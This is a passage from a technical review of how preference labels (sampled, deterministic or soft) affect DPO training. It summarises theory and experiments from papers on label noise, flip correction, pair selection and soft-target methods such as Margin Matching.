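Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this comparison in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*. They study labels that can take values between 0 and 1, such as 0.5 for a tie or 0.75 for "slightly better". Their main assumption is that the average label for each pair equals the true preference probability. Sampled and soft labels satisfy this assumption when that probability is σ(reward gap), but deterministic labels don't.

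All labels that satisfy the assumption give the same expected DPO loss. For finite data, the theorem compares their Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely a class of models can make its losses on the training examples follow random plus and minus signs. A class with higher complexity can fit more noise, so the guarantee on its performance on new data is weaker.

Liu and colleagues show that complexity is no greater with soft labels than with any coarser unbiased label, and is highest with binary labels. They extend the result to DPO. A coarser label adds randomness to the finer one, and a class of models can fit that randomness. For example, if the true probability is 0.8, a binary label has a variance of 0.16. If the labeller can also record a tie as 0.5, and does so with probability 0.4 and otherwise gives 1, the average is still 0.8 but the variance falls to 0.06. The soft label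 is always 0.8, so its variance is zero.

The theorem gives an order but not the size of the differences, so it can't predict how much a particular run would gain from soft labels. The order also doesn't include deterministic labels. Like soft labels, these have no sampling variance, but they change the expected loss, so comparing them with sampled labels requires weighing their bias against the variance of sampled labels.

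Liu and colleagues apply the same reasoning to knowledge distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's predicted probabilities. Sampling labels from these probabilities adds variance compared with training on them directly, and the student inherits the teacher's errors either way. In DPO the reward model is the teacher, so soft labels remove the sampling noise but do not correct any miscalibration in the reward model.

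### How much data a correct ranking needs

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, treat random flips and sampled labels as separate kinds of noise. Random flips reverse each label with the same probability ε, while sampled labels follow σ(reward gap / ω), where ω acts as the label temperature. Their bounds cover DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related method with a hinge loss.

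The bound applies to ranking error, the share of new pairs on which the trained policy's margin has the wrong sign. A policy with a margin of 1 and a policy with a margin of 50 score equally well on this measure, so the bound doesn't show whether the margins match the Bradley-Terry target.

The mathematical model is much simpler than a language model writing full answers. Each response is a single token. The prompt embeddings, which are the vectors the network computes before its last layer, form two clusters on a sphere. One token is the better response to prompts in one cluster, and the preference is reversed in the other. Training adjusts only the last layer and stops early, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value.

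In this setting, the first update points along the difference between the average embeddings of the two labelled groups. Flipping labels at random with probability ε mixes the groups, which on average multiplies this difference by 1 − 2ε without changing its direction. The random error in the averages falls roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of samples, so the ranking is preserved as long as 1 − 2ε is large compared with that error.

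For well-separated clusters, at least 25 samples and at least 64 embedding dimensions, Im and Li prove that with high probability

ranking error ≤ c · exp(−dγ² / (5(2 + γ)))

Here d is the number of dimensions, γ measures how tightly each cluster is concentrated, and c is a constant. The flip rate ε doesn't appear on the right-hand side, but it must stay below one half by a margin that shrinks as √(log N / N). The required number of samples therefore grows at least as 1/(1 − 2ε)², ignoring logarithmic factors. Near ε = 0.5, the expected error rises roughly linearly towards one half, the error of random guessing.

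The same bound holds for sampled labels, with a small correction that vanishes in high dimensions and with ε replaced by a rate that bounds the expected share of labels contradicting the ranking. Sampled labels contradict the ranking mostly near the boundary between the clusters, so the correct labels come disproportionately from prompts far from the boundary, which helps the proof.

They also remark that the theorem should apply with the average flip rate when samples have different rates. If so, with the toy case's disagreement rate of 14.5% at T = 1, a correct ranking would need about twice as much data as with deterministic labels. It would need 5 times as much at T = 2 and about 100 times as much at T = 10. These are only rough scalings, because the theorem's constants are large or unspecified.

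Im and Li also fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of short statements about a model's own behaviour. For both kinds of noise, accuracy began to fall at a higher disagreement rate on the set whose two classes were further apart in the embeddings. To produce a 25% disagreement rate by sampling, they needed ω = 4.8 on one set and ω = 26 on the other, because the two sets' scores were on different scales.

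Their results support deterministic labels when data are scarce and the only aim is to reproduce the reward model's ranking. With enough data, sampled labels give nearly the same ranking and also carry information about reward gaps that a ranking measure does not capture.

### Correcting for flips at one fixed rate

Some methods try to undo label noise by changing the loss. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each label starts as a Bradley-Terry draw and that some later error then reverses it with probability ε. The rate is the same for every pair, below one half, and known to the developer. Their method, rDPO, uses the loss

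[(1 − ε) · loss for the recorded winner − ε · loss for the recorded loser] / (1 − 2ε)

The "loss for the recorded loser" is the pair's DPO loss with its label reversed. The whole expression, averaged over the flips, equals the DPO loss on the original label. Because the DPO loss is linear in the label, the correction is equivalent to replacing a with (a − ε)/(1 − 2ε). At ε = 0.1, a label of 1 becomes 1.125 and a label of 0 becomes −0.125. At ε = 0.4, they become 3 and −2.

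Moving the labels apart corrects the average but multiplies the variance of the recorded labels by 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is 25 at ε = 0.4. Label smoothing moves the labels closer together, replacing 1 and 0 with 1 − ε and ε. This lowers the variance but leaves the average biased.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the average reward of the rDPO policy falls short of the optimal policy's by an amount of order

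(1 / (1 − 2ε)) · √(d / n)

n is the number of labelled pairs and d the number of policy parameters. The result applies to log-linear policies, in which the log-probability of a response is a weighted sum of fixed features plus a normalising term. It also requires bounded rewards and parameters, and a reference policy whose responses vary in every direction of the feature space. rDPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs to reach the same guarantee as with unflipped labels.

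Setting ε = 0 turns this into a bound for ordinary DPO on Bradley-Terry draws. Labels sampled from a reward model at T = 1 are such draws, so the bound applies to them without correction under the same assumptions. It doesn't apply to deterministic labels, because it assumes that optimal parameters with finite values would generate the labels.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. They scored the responses with a sentiment classifier, kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, and flipped 40% of the labels at random. After 1,000 steps, DPO had a mean reward of 0.88, while rDPO had 0.99, the same as DPO on unflipped labels. The labels were deterministic before the flips, and each had the same chance of being flipped, so rDPO's correction matched the noise. They measured only reward, which doesn't penalise excessive margins.

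Applying rDPO to sampled labels would be a mistake. A draw in which B beats A is part of the Bradley-Terry distribution, not an error added to a Bradley-Terry label. The appropriate flip rate for sampled labels at T = 1 is therefore zero, even though 14.5% of them contradict the ranking in the toy case.

Suppose a developer enters 0.145 as the flip rate anyway. The correction would raise the average label for A against B from 0.73 to 0.83, and so raise the target margin from 1 to about 1.6 at β = 1. The average label would rise from 0.88 to 1.04 for B against C, and from 0.95 to 1.14 for A against C. Because these last two corrected labels exceed 1, they are not valid probabilities, and the corrected loss for each pair, considered separately, would fall without limit as the margin grew.

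Even a developer who wanted to recover the reward model's ranking couldn't do it with a single rate, because 14.5% corrects the pair A against B too little and the other two pairs too much. Correcting each pair at its own rate would turn every average label into 1, which is the deterministic label the developer could have read directly from the scores.

### Estimating a separate flip rate for each pair

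Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, drop the assumption of one rate. Their method, FA-DPO, gives each pair its own flip probability ε and uses the loss

loss = −log[(1 − ε) · p + ε · (1 − p)]

where p is the policy's implied probability that the recorded winner is better. The bracket is the probability of seeing the recorded label, whether or not a flip occurred. A logistic regression estimates ε from the lengths of the two responses, their log-probabilities under the policy, and the rewards that the policy implies for them. Training alternates between updating this regression and updating the policy.

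The push from a recorded label is the ordinary DPO push multiplied by

(1 − 2ε)p / [(1 − 2ε)p + ε]

When ε = 0, this factor is 1 and the method reduces to DPO. When ε = 0.5, the factor is 0, so the pair has no effect on the policy. Above 0.5, the factor is negative and the update favours the recorded loser.

Xu and colleagues prove that, if the flip rates are correct, this loss has the same minimum on flipped data as the ordinary loss has on clean data. They also prove that the regression converges quickly if the policy already predicts the clean preferences correctly. Each proof assumes the other half of the method is right, which may explain why a warm-up phase mattered in their tests. When the models took turns training for 20 batches each, accuracy was 98.6% with the warm-up and 85.0% without it.

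FA-DPO, like rDPO, assumes that any flip happens after a Bradley-Terry draw, so a purely sampled label has a flip rate of zero. The labels for one pair aren't enough to determine the flip rate. If B wins 27% of its comparisons with A, the true probability of preferring A could be 0.73 with no flips, or 1 with a 27% flip rate. DPO has a finite target only in the first case. FA-DPO can distinguish the two cases only by using patterns across pairs, such as more frequent flips among long responses. When a reward model supplies the labels, the developer knows how the code produced them and doesn't need to estimate the flip rate.

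FA-DPO can also be applied to deterministic labels, with ε set to the chance that a Bradley-Terry draw would contradict them. Its push at the start of training is then β(q − 0.5), the same as the soft label's. Later, the soft-label push reaches zero when the policy's implied probability equals q, but FA-DPO keeps raising the margin because it treats the uncertainty as labelling error and the recorded winner as probably correct.

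Xu and colleagues tested FA-DPO on flips that depended on features of the responses. With 40% of the UltraFeedback labels flipped and a model with 1 billion parameters, FA-DPO ranked 71% of clean test pairs correctly, against 52% for DPO and 48% for rDPO. A fixed-rate correction can therefore do worse than no correction when the flips depend on the pair. But the test favours FA-DPO, because the flips came from a logistic model like the one it fits. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates the reliability of each annotator and the probability that each label is correct. With a single reward model as the annotator, RE-PO has only one reliability to estimate, and if that estimate is below 1, it will discount some legitimate draws as mistakes.

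### Reducing the variance between pairs

Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, aim to reduce variance without assuming that labels have been flipped. Their method, VRPO, first trains an auxiliary preference model, which predicts the probability that each response wins. It then trains the policy on a loss with three parts:

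loss on the recorded label − loss on the auxiliary model's probability for the same pair + average loss on the auxiliary model's probabilities for new pairs from the reference policy

If the recorded pairs also come from the reference policy, subtracting their predicted loss and adding the average over new pairs doesn't change the expected loss, because the two terms cancel on average. Their random errors don't cancel, so the difference between the terms corrects the loss when the recorded pairs happen to be unrepresentative.

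VRPO's correction reduces the variation between pairs, but not the variance of the label draw. For a recorded pair, the first two parts together give a push of β(a − p̂), where p̂ is the auxiliary model's probability. A sampled label still contributes a variance of β²q(1 − q), because p̂ doesn't change from one draw to the next.

Ye and colleagues' theorem fits this reading. They show that VRPO lowers the variance of the estimated parameters when the policy's preference model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces the true preferences. They assume a known reference policy and an auxiliary model whose error vanishes as the data grow. If the preference model is correctly specified, the leading term of the variance reduction is zero, because the average push at the optimum is zero for every pair. There is then no variation between pairs to remove, and the noise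 from the label draw remains.

When a reward model supplies the labels, σ(reward gap) can serve as the auxiliary probability, so no extra model is needed. If the developer also uses σ(reward gap) as the soft label, the first two parts of the VRPO loss cancel exactly, leaving ordinary soft-label DPO on new pairs from the reference policy. In this setting, the developer reduces the variance between pairs by generating more responses and scoring them with the reward model.

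## Experiments that vary the labels and hold the rest fixed

In theory, sampled labels keep a policy closer to its reference than deterministic labels do, and require more data to teach it the same ranking. Measuring either effect requires an experiment that changes the labels and keeps the responses, scores and training settings the same. Few researchers have run one with DPO. The most complete attempt dates from 2024 and used models that are small by current standards.

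### Three simulated labellers and one gold reward model

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler studied summarising Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and giving helpful replies in a dialogue (Anthropic-Helpful). For each task, they fine-tuned T5-Large (770 million parameters) to serve as the reference policy, then trained T5-XXL (11 billion parameters) on the task's preference pairs and treated it as the gold reward model.

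The reference policy wrote eight responses to each prompt, and Gao and colleagues grouped these at random into four pairs. A simulated labeller then picked the winner of each pair. They built three such labellers:

- The random labeller reverses the gold model's verdict with a fixed probability, whatever the reward gap.
- The stochastic labeller draws the winner with probability σ(reward gap / T), so it produces sampled labels.
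- The Gaussian labeller adds normally distributed noise to each gold score and then always picks the higher one. It imitates a pipeline that labels deterministically with an imperfect reward model.

They tuned each labeller until it contradicted the gold ranking at a target rate, from 5% to 50%. At the low end, all three labellers approach deterministic gold labels. The main runs used β = 0.5. They measured success by win rate, the share of held-out prompts on which the gold model scored the trained policy's response above the reference policy's.

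### What more disagreement cost

As the disagreement rate rose, win rates fell slowly at first and then steeply. Ten more points of disagreement lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when the disagreement rate was below 30%, and by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. The trained policy still beat the reference on more than half the prompts at a disagreement rate of 45%, but at 50% training made the policy worse.

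The factor 1 − 2ε roughly predicts this shape. Going from 20% to 30% random flips reduces the average training signal from 0.6 to 0.4 of its full strength, while going from 40% to 50% removes the remaining 0.2.

*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) reports a more recent test, which trained Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-3-1.7B with DPO on randomly flipped labels, in two series of runs per model. Across the four series, flipping 20% of the labels lowered the win rate over the starting model by 5.0 to 8.5 points, and flipping 40% lowered it by a further 8.5 to 10.9 points. In the strongest series, the win rate was 85.4% with no flips, 80.4% with 20% flipped and 69.8% with 40% flipped. The drops at flip rates up to 40% are similar to or smaller than those in the T5 experiments.

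### Whether the kind of noise matters

Gao and colleagues found no significant difference between the three labellers at the same disagreement rate. They concluded that performance depends on the disagreement rate, not the type of noise.

That is a little surprising, because sampling mislabels mostly near-ties, where choosing the wrong response lowers the gold score only slightly. On TL;DR at T = 1, sampling would lower the average gold score of the recorded winner by about 0.19 points, compared with about 0.36 for random flips at the same rate. Both figures assume normally distributed reward gaps with the spread estimated below. Perhaps the win rate is too coarse to show the difference, since it ignores how far apart two scores are. Variation between training runs may also have hidden it.

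The conclusion doesn't extend to every kind of noise. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports DPO runs with Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dialogue data, in which labels were flipped either at random or depending on response length. The measure is reward accuracy, the share of pairs that the policy's implied rewards rank correctly.

| Flipped labels | Random flips | Length-dependent flips |
|---|---|---|
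| 0% | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% |

The length-dependent column doesn't fall steadily, so the individual values are probably noisy, but it is lower at every rate above zero. A policy can learn a pattern such as "the longer response wins", which random flips don't have, and more data will only reinforce the pattern.

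Sampled labels are closer to the harmless case because, for a given reward gap, chance alone determines whether a label contradicts the ranking. The Gaussian labeller is harmless for a similar reason, so using it to represent a flawed reward model can understate the harm. Real reward models can have errors that depend on length or style, and deterministic labels would pass these on to the policy.

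### Reading the temperature table at T = 1

Gao and colleagues chose temperatures to reach target rates, so they didn't single out T = 1, the plain Bradley-Terry draw, but their list of temperatures allows an estimate for it. The last two columns below multiply T by their β of 0.5 to give the KL coefficient for which DPO's target under sampled labels is optimal.

| Disagreement rate | T, TL;DR | T, Anthropic | βT, TL;DR | βT, Anthropic |
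|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 10% | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 20% | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| 25% | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| 30% | 1.75 | 1.06 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| 40% | 3.90 | 2.45 | 1.95 | 1.23 |
| 45% | 8.00 | 4.95 | 4.00 | 2.48 |

By interpolation, sampling at T = 1 contradicts the gold ranking on about 21% of TL;DR pairs and 29% of Anthropic pairs. The temperatures are roughly consistent with normally distributed reward gaps, with a standard deviation of about 2.1 on TL;DR and 1.3 on the Anthropic data. Half the TL;DR pairs would then have a gap below 1.4, so near-ties would be common.

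Both disagreement rates, 21% on TL;DR and 29% on the Anthropic data, fall on the gentler part of the win-rate curve, where each point of disagreement lowers the win rate by less than one point. Switching from deterministic labels to sampling at T = 1 would therefore lower the win rate by less than 21 and 29 points, respectively. These are loose upper limits, because the curve is flattest where disagreement is lowest. The newer Llama and Qwen runs suggest smaller drops, about 5 to 9 points at a rate of 21% and 10 to 13 at 29%, if sampled labels do as much harm as random flips.

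A higher temperature also moves DPO's target closer to the reference policy, which explains some of the drop in win rate. On TL;DR, the target at a 5% rate is the optimum for a KL coefficient of 0.10. At 40%, it is the optimum for a coefficient of 1.95, almost 20 times as large. The policy trained at the higher temperature would therefore have a lower expected reward even with unlimited data. At T = 1, the target is exactly the optimum for the coefficient of 0.5 that Gao and colleagues set, so part of the win rate lost by sampling is the intended effect of the KL penalty.

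### The same gold model labelled and judged

Like an average score, the win rate doesn't penalise departure from the reference policy, so it favours deterministic labels. Using the gold reward model as the judge adds to this advantage, because any quirk in its scoring that the trained policy exploits also raises the policy's win rate. A separate judge might penalise the policy with the largest margins, but judging with the gold model can't expose that model's own mistakes. The experiment can therefore show how well DPO follows the gold model under different labels, but not which labels produce the responses people would like best.

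Gao and colleagues also say that, with enough data and labels that all agree with the gold ranking, DPO is optimal or near-optimal for the KL-regularised objective. They credit this to Rafailov and colleagues and to Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues. But Rafailov's derivation treats labels as Bradley-Terry draws, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that deterministic preferences make DPO ignore the KL penalty.

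The remark holds for raw reward, since always giving the best response maximises it. For the regularised objective, whether it holds depends on β and on how unlikely the best response was to begin with. In the toy case at β = 0.5, the deterministic target scores 2.45 on the objective against an optimum of 2.52, a much smaller shortfall than at β = 1.

The toy case, however, makes deterministic labels look better than they should, because with only three responses the KL is at most 1.1. A real summary is one of a vast number of possible texts. Suppose the best summary has a probability of e⁻³⁰ under the reference policy, which is plausible for a text of about 30 words. A policy that always produced it would have a KL of 30, which at β = 0.5 is a penalty of 15 points of reward. If the reward gaps were similar in size to those in the TL;DR data, the score would rise by perhaps a third of that,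 so the policy would do worse on this objective than the untrained reference. Real training stops long before that point, but we don't know how far these runs moved from the reference, because Gao and colleagues report win rates and not KL.

### Stronger regularisation and confidence filtering

Gao and colleagues found that raising β, which holds the policy closer to the reference, generally did not protect it from noisy labels. With random and stochastic noise on TL;DR, raising β sometimes lowered the win rate. Higher dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did significant harm.

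With sampled labels, raising β should not offset a higher temperature, because both shrink the target margins. Offsetting the temperature requires a lower β. At a 40% disagreement rate on TL;DR, β would have to fall from 0.5 to about 0.13 to restore the target that sampling at T = 1 gives.

Filtering the pairs worked better. Gao and colleagues measured confidence in each pair as σ(reward gap), computed from the gold scores, and dropped every pair below a threshold. With stochastic or Gaussian noise, a threshold of 0.8 consistently and significantly improved performance on both tasks, even though it removed more than half the pairs without replacing them. Very high thresholds such as 0.99 left too little data and made performance worse.

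A confidence of 0.8 corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.4. If reward gaps follow the normal distributions estimated above, this filter would reduce the disagreement rate at T = 1 from 21% to about 9% on TL;DR, and from 29% to about 13% on the Anthropic data. It doesn't change the rate of random flips, which are equally common among wide and narrow gaps. Filtering the random-flip runs also kept only wide-gap pairs but didn't improve results, so the filter's benefit seems to come from removing wrong labels.

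The filter needs the gold scores, which already determine the correct label for every pair. In practice, a developer would have to estimate confidence some other way. When a reward model supplies the labels, dropping the near-ties also removes most of the difference between sampling a label and always preferring the higher-scoring response.

### Reward models trained on simulated annotations

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, ran a much larger set of experiments, covering all 12,960 combinations of six language models, two datasets, three ways of sampling responses, six levels of annotation noise, three kinds of reward model, four amounts of annotation and five random seeds. A simulated annotator picks the better response with probability sigmoid(*c* × reward gap), where *c* is the inverse of the label temperature, so the six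 noise levels amount to six temperatures.

These runs train reward models, not DPO policies. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, because it is used to identify the good ones. Any increasing transformation of the true reward would do. They therefore propose an ordinary classifier as an alternative to the Bradley-Terry model. But a policy trained with a KL penalty also depends on the size of the gaps between rewards, so a result that favours some labels for ranking doesn't carry over to DPO.

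Their account of where Bradley-Terry probabilities come from helps interpret the two labelling rules. Each annotator adds a personal bias to each response's true reward and always prefers the response with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, a randomly chosen annotator prefers y₁ with probability σ(reward gap). On this reading, a sampled label is one randomly chosen annotator's preference, and a deterministic label is the majority preference of all annotators. If the biases were normally distributed instead, a developer would have to sample from the Thurstone model, which replaces the sigmoid with the cumulative normal curve.

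Sun and colleagues also consider what a model can learn from only one label per pair. Public leaderboards can estimate a separate score for each chatbot because each appears in many comparisons; one leaderboard they cite has 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models. In preference data, each response typically appears in only one comparison. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network can still learn the win probabilities as the number of pairs grows, if the true reward is a smooth enough function of the response's embedding and training comes close to the best fit. This supports the idea that a model can learn the size of reward gaps from single sampled labels when it generalises across pairs. These runs do not test whether DPO on a large language model does the same.

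They recommend also comparing responses to different prompts, which can give a reward model more varied pairs. Standard DPO can't use such pairs because the normalizing term Z(x) depends on the prompt and wouldn't cancel.

### How pair selection changes the stakes

Gao and colleagues paired responses at random, which produces many near-ties. Many pipelines instead pair the best-scored response with the worst. The table gives estimates of how often sampling at T = 1 would contradict the gold ranking under each pairing method. They assume that scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution whose spread is the same for every prompt and is set to match the rates for random pairs.

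| Pair | TL;DR | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Two random responses | 21% | 29% |
| Best and worst of 4 | 8% | 16% |
| Best and worst of 8 | 3% | 9% |
| Best and worst of 16 | 1% | 5% |

With 16 responses on TL;DR, the two rules would give different labels for about one pair in a hundred, so the developer would get almost deterministic labels either way.

The score units can matter even more than the choice of pair. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) scored 400 responses to each of two prompts with two popular reward models. The standard deviations of the scores for the two prompts were 0.004 and 0.010 with ArmoRM, and 3.7 and 5.4 with a Skywork model. Labels sampled at T = 1 would contradict the reward model's ranking on nearly half of random pairs with the ArmoRM scores, but on only 7% to 10% with the Skywork scores. To match the TL;DR disagreement rate, the ArmoRM temperature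 would have to be between about 0.003 and 0.006.

In their own experiments, Xiao and colleagues always labelled the higher-scoring response as the winner and varied which responses they paired. They trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, in base and instruction-tuned versions. For each prompt they drew 200 responses and selected seven by score: the best, the worst, and those nearest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. They trained a separate policy on each of the 21 possible pairings.

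Some results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, measured by length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, were as follows.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 43.1% |
| Best | 2 SD below the mean | 48.1% |
| 2 SD above the mean | 2 SD below the mean | 48.2% |
| 2 SD above the mean | Mean | 47.8% |
| 2 SD above the mean | 1 SD above the mean | 34.6% |
| Best | 2 SD above the mean | 25.9% |

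The widest reward gap didn't produce the best policy. Halving a gap of four standard deviations barely reduced performance, but very narrow gaps did poorly. Best-versus-worst pairs also produced the lowest training loss, which Xiao and colleagues take as a possible sign of overfitting. They found that performance often declined when they drew more responses and kept the best and worst. Their remedy was to choose the best response from the whole pool and reject the worst of five random ones.

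These experiments did not vary the labels, so they can't show that deterministic labels caused the poor results on pairs with narrow score gaps. The labelling rules differ most on these pairs, but two responses with similar scores may offer little to learn from under either rule.

### The quality of the chosen response

A wide reward gap usually comes with a better chosen response, and Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and used a 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model as an oracle to rank the responses. In one experiment, they varied the gap by changing only the rejected responses. The last column below shows the calculated probability that sampling at T = 1 would reverse the label of a pair with the average gap.

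| Chosen responses | Average gap | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Reversed at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-scoring set | 1.34 | 28.4% | 21% |
| Lower-scoring set | 4.51 | 29.2% | 1% |
| Higher-scoring set | 1.92 | 31.6% | 13% |
| Higher-scoring set | 3.54 | 33.0% | 3% |

Widening the gap added only 0.8 or 1.4 points. In a related comparison, improving the chosen responses while keeping the gap about the same added 7.1 or 8.7 points. The true reversal rates would be somewhat higher than those in the table, because the narrower gaps in each set add more reversals than the wider ones remove.

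Pan and colleagues explain the result with a formula for the policy that minimises the DPO loss. It multiplies each response's reference probability by the ratio of how often the response wins to how often it loses, raised to the power 1/β. A response that always wins has an infinite ratio, which is the familiar problem with deterministic labels. The formula assumes that winners and losers are drawn independently, but in labelled pairs they aren't. For the toy case with sampled labels and β = 1, the formula gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.79, 0.20 and 0.01, while the correct target is 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04.

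If the chosen response matters most, sampling could do harm by sometimes recording the worse response as chosen. At T = 1, this lowers the average score of the recorded winner by the reward gap times the chance of a reversal. That product is small for near-ties, because a reversal loses little, and for wide gaps, because reversals are rare. It peaks at 0.28 points, for a gap of about 1.3. In Pan and colleagues' data, one extra point of score in the chosen responses went with roughly 2 to 4 points of win rate, so the resulting loss in win rate would be about one point at most. This rough estimate leaves out the harm done by pushing down the better response, but it suggests that sampled labels may do less harm than random flips at the same rate.

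### Choosing pairs for what their labels reveal

A developer who samples labels has a reason to avoid pairs with very wide reward gaps, because each label gives less information about the size of the gap as the gap widens. The statistical information in one label is q(1 − q), which is also the label's variance. It is 0.25 for an exact tie, 0.20 for a gap of 1 and 0.05 for a gap of 3.

*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, by Han, Goyal and Ma, treats pair selection as an optimisation problem. They assume Bradley-Terry labels, which rules out deterministic ones, and a policy class that contains the optimum. Under these assumptions and some regularity conditions, the trained policy's shortfall on the KL-regularised objective shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of labelled pairs, with a constant that depends on which pairs the developer compares. Their method chooses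 the pairs that best determine the policy parameters that affect this objective. Because no labels exist yet, it uses the reference policy as a guide.

In simulations where the rewards were set close together, their selection clearly beat choosing pairs at random. Concentrating on responses that the reference policy already favoured did poorly and hardly improved with more labels. They also trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, using only 175 labelled pairs. Selecting one pair from eight responses to each prompt produced policies with a better trade-off between reward and KL than training on arbitrary pairs. On Anthropic's dialogue data, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, their selection also performed better at budgets of 80,400 and 96,480 pairs.

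### The missing direct comparison

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a current language model on the same scored pairs with both deterministic and sampled labels and measured the trade-off between reward and KL. Im and Li's Llama-3.1-8B runs come closest. They included sampled labels at several temperatures, but measured only ranking accuracy, on short statements. Most other recent experiments flip labels at random or by a rule. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) rightly treats such flips as a different problem from preferences that are uncertain to begin with.

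The experiment would be easy to add to an existing pipeline, since the responses and scores already exist and only the labels change. It would need randomly paired responses as well as best-versus-worst pairs, because best-versus-worst pairs alone could make the rules look equivalent. The label temperature would have to suit the scale of the reward model's scores. Each rule would also need its own range of β values, with reward plotted against KL for each rule. The trained models would need a judge other than the reward model that supplied the labels.

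## Experiments that train on the probability itself

Researchers have compared deterministic labels with soft labels more often than with sampled ones. Soft labels train DPO toward the same policy as sampled labels, but without the variance that sampling adds, so these experiments also help show whether it is worth preserving the reward gap in the labels. Most of them date from 2024.

The examples below compare A with B, with a reward gap of 1 and q = 0.73. As before, u is β times the policy margin of the higher-scoring response over the other, and σ(u) is the win probability that the policy implies for the higher-scoring response. The push is how far gradient descent moves the margin, apart from a factor of the learning rate.

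### One smoothing rate for every pair

Mitchell proposed conservative DPO in 2023. It assumes that every label has the same small probability ε of being wrong, and softens all labels by that amount:

loss = −(1 − ε) · log σ(u) − ε · log σ(−u)

The push is β(1 − ε − σ(u)). It reaches zero when the policy's implied win probability is 1 − ε, so the target margin is finite. In PyTorch's DPO code, ε is a setting called label smoothing, which applies to every pair in the run.

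With ε = 0.1, the push for A against B starts at 0.40β and stops at u = 2.2, where the implied win probability is 0.90 instead of 0.73. The other two pairs, B against C and A against C, also have a target of 0.90. One policy can't meet all three targets, because the log-odds for A against C must equal the sum of the other two. With β = 1 and a uniform reference, the best compromise gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.81, 0.16 and 0.03, while the regularised optimum is 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. Setting ε to 0.27 would give A against B the right target of 0.73, but A against C would get the same target. Conservative DPO therefore prevents infinite margins but doesn't use the reward gaps.

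### A separate target for each pair

*Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2024) gives each pair its own target, q = σ(γ · quality gap), where γ is the inverse of the label temperature. The loss is the soft-label DPO loss from the earlier sections, with a push of β(q − σ(u)). For A against B at γ = 1, the push starts at 0.23β and reaches zero at u = 1. If training on other pairs raises u to 2, the push becomes −0.15β and lowers the margin back toward 1.

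They trained two Gemma models on two datasets. In UltraFeedback, the quality gap was the difference between GPT-4's ratings of the two responses, each from 1 to 10. In SHP, a collection of Reddit replies, the gap came from users' votes. They chose γ by validation accuracy. The table gives GPT-4's scores out of 10 on MT-bench, a set of two-turn conversations.

| Model and data | Before preference training | DPO | Margin Matching |
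|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, UltraFeedback | 4.73 | 6.09 | 6.10 |
| Gemma 2B, SHP | 4.73 | 5.13 | 5.57 |
| Gemma 7B, UltraFeedback | 6.84 | 7.40 | 7.53 |
| Gemma 7B, SHP | 6.84 | 6.49 | 7.23 |

On Llama 3 8B with UltraFeedback, DPO scored 7.41 and Margin Matching scored 7.58. On Gemma 7B, conservative DPO scored 7.12 at both ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, lower than both DPO and Margin Matching.

This comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the label, because both methods train on the same pairs and their losses differ only in the target. However, Margin Matching has one more setting to tune, and its gains on UltraFeedback are small compared with other variation in the scores. When Kim and colleagues removed the 6% of pairs with equal ratings, DPO's score on Gemma 7B fell from 7.40 to 6.93. Tied pairs don't show which response is better, so the 0.47 drop suggests that training runs vary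 by more than the 0.13 that Margin Matching gained. The gain of 0.74 on SHP is harder to explain by variation between runs.

The training curves fit the theory better than the small score differences do. In the third pass through UltraFeedback, the 7B DPO model's margins on validation pairs rose sharply and its MT-bench score fell, while the model trained on soft targets kept moderate margins and its score rose. The soft-target model's implied probabilities were also much better calibrated on human preference data from other sources. It averaged 75.6% accuracy on RewardBench, a test of how well a model ranks responses, against 73.0% for DPO.

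Kim and colleagues also trained reward models on soft targets. They then sampled up to 256 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. The chosen answers kept improving with more samples when the reward models were trained on soft targets, but quality peaked at 64 samples with ordinary reward models, which suggests that the ordinary models were easier to overoptimise.

### Multiplying the margin by 2q − 1

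Furuta and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, use the probability to scale the margin. They replace the winner's probability in the DPO loss with a weighted geometric average of both responses' probabilities, π(y₁)^q · π(y₂)^(1−q), and swap the weights for the loser. Taking logarithms leaves

loss = −log σ((2q − 1) · u)

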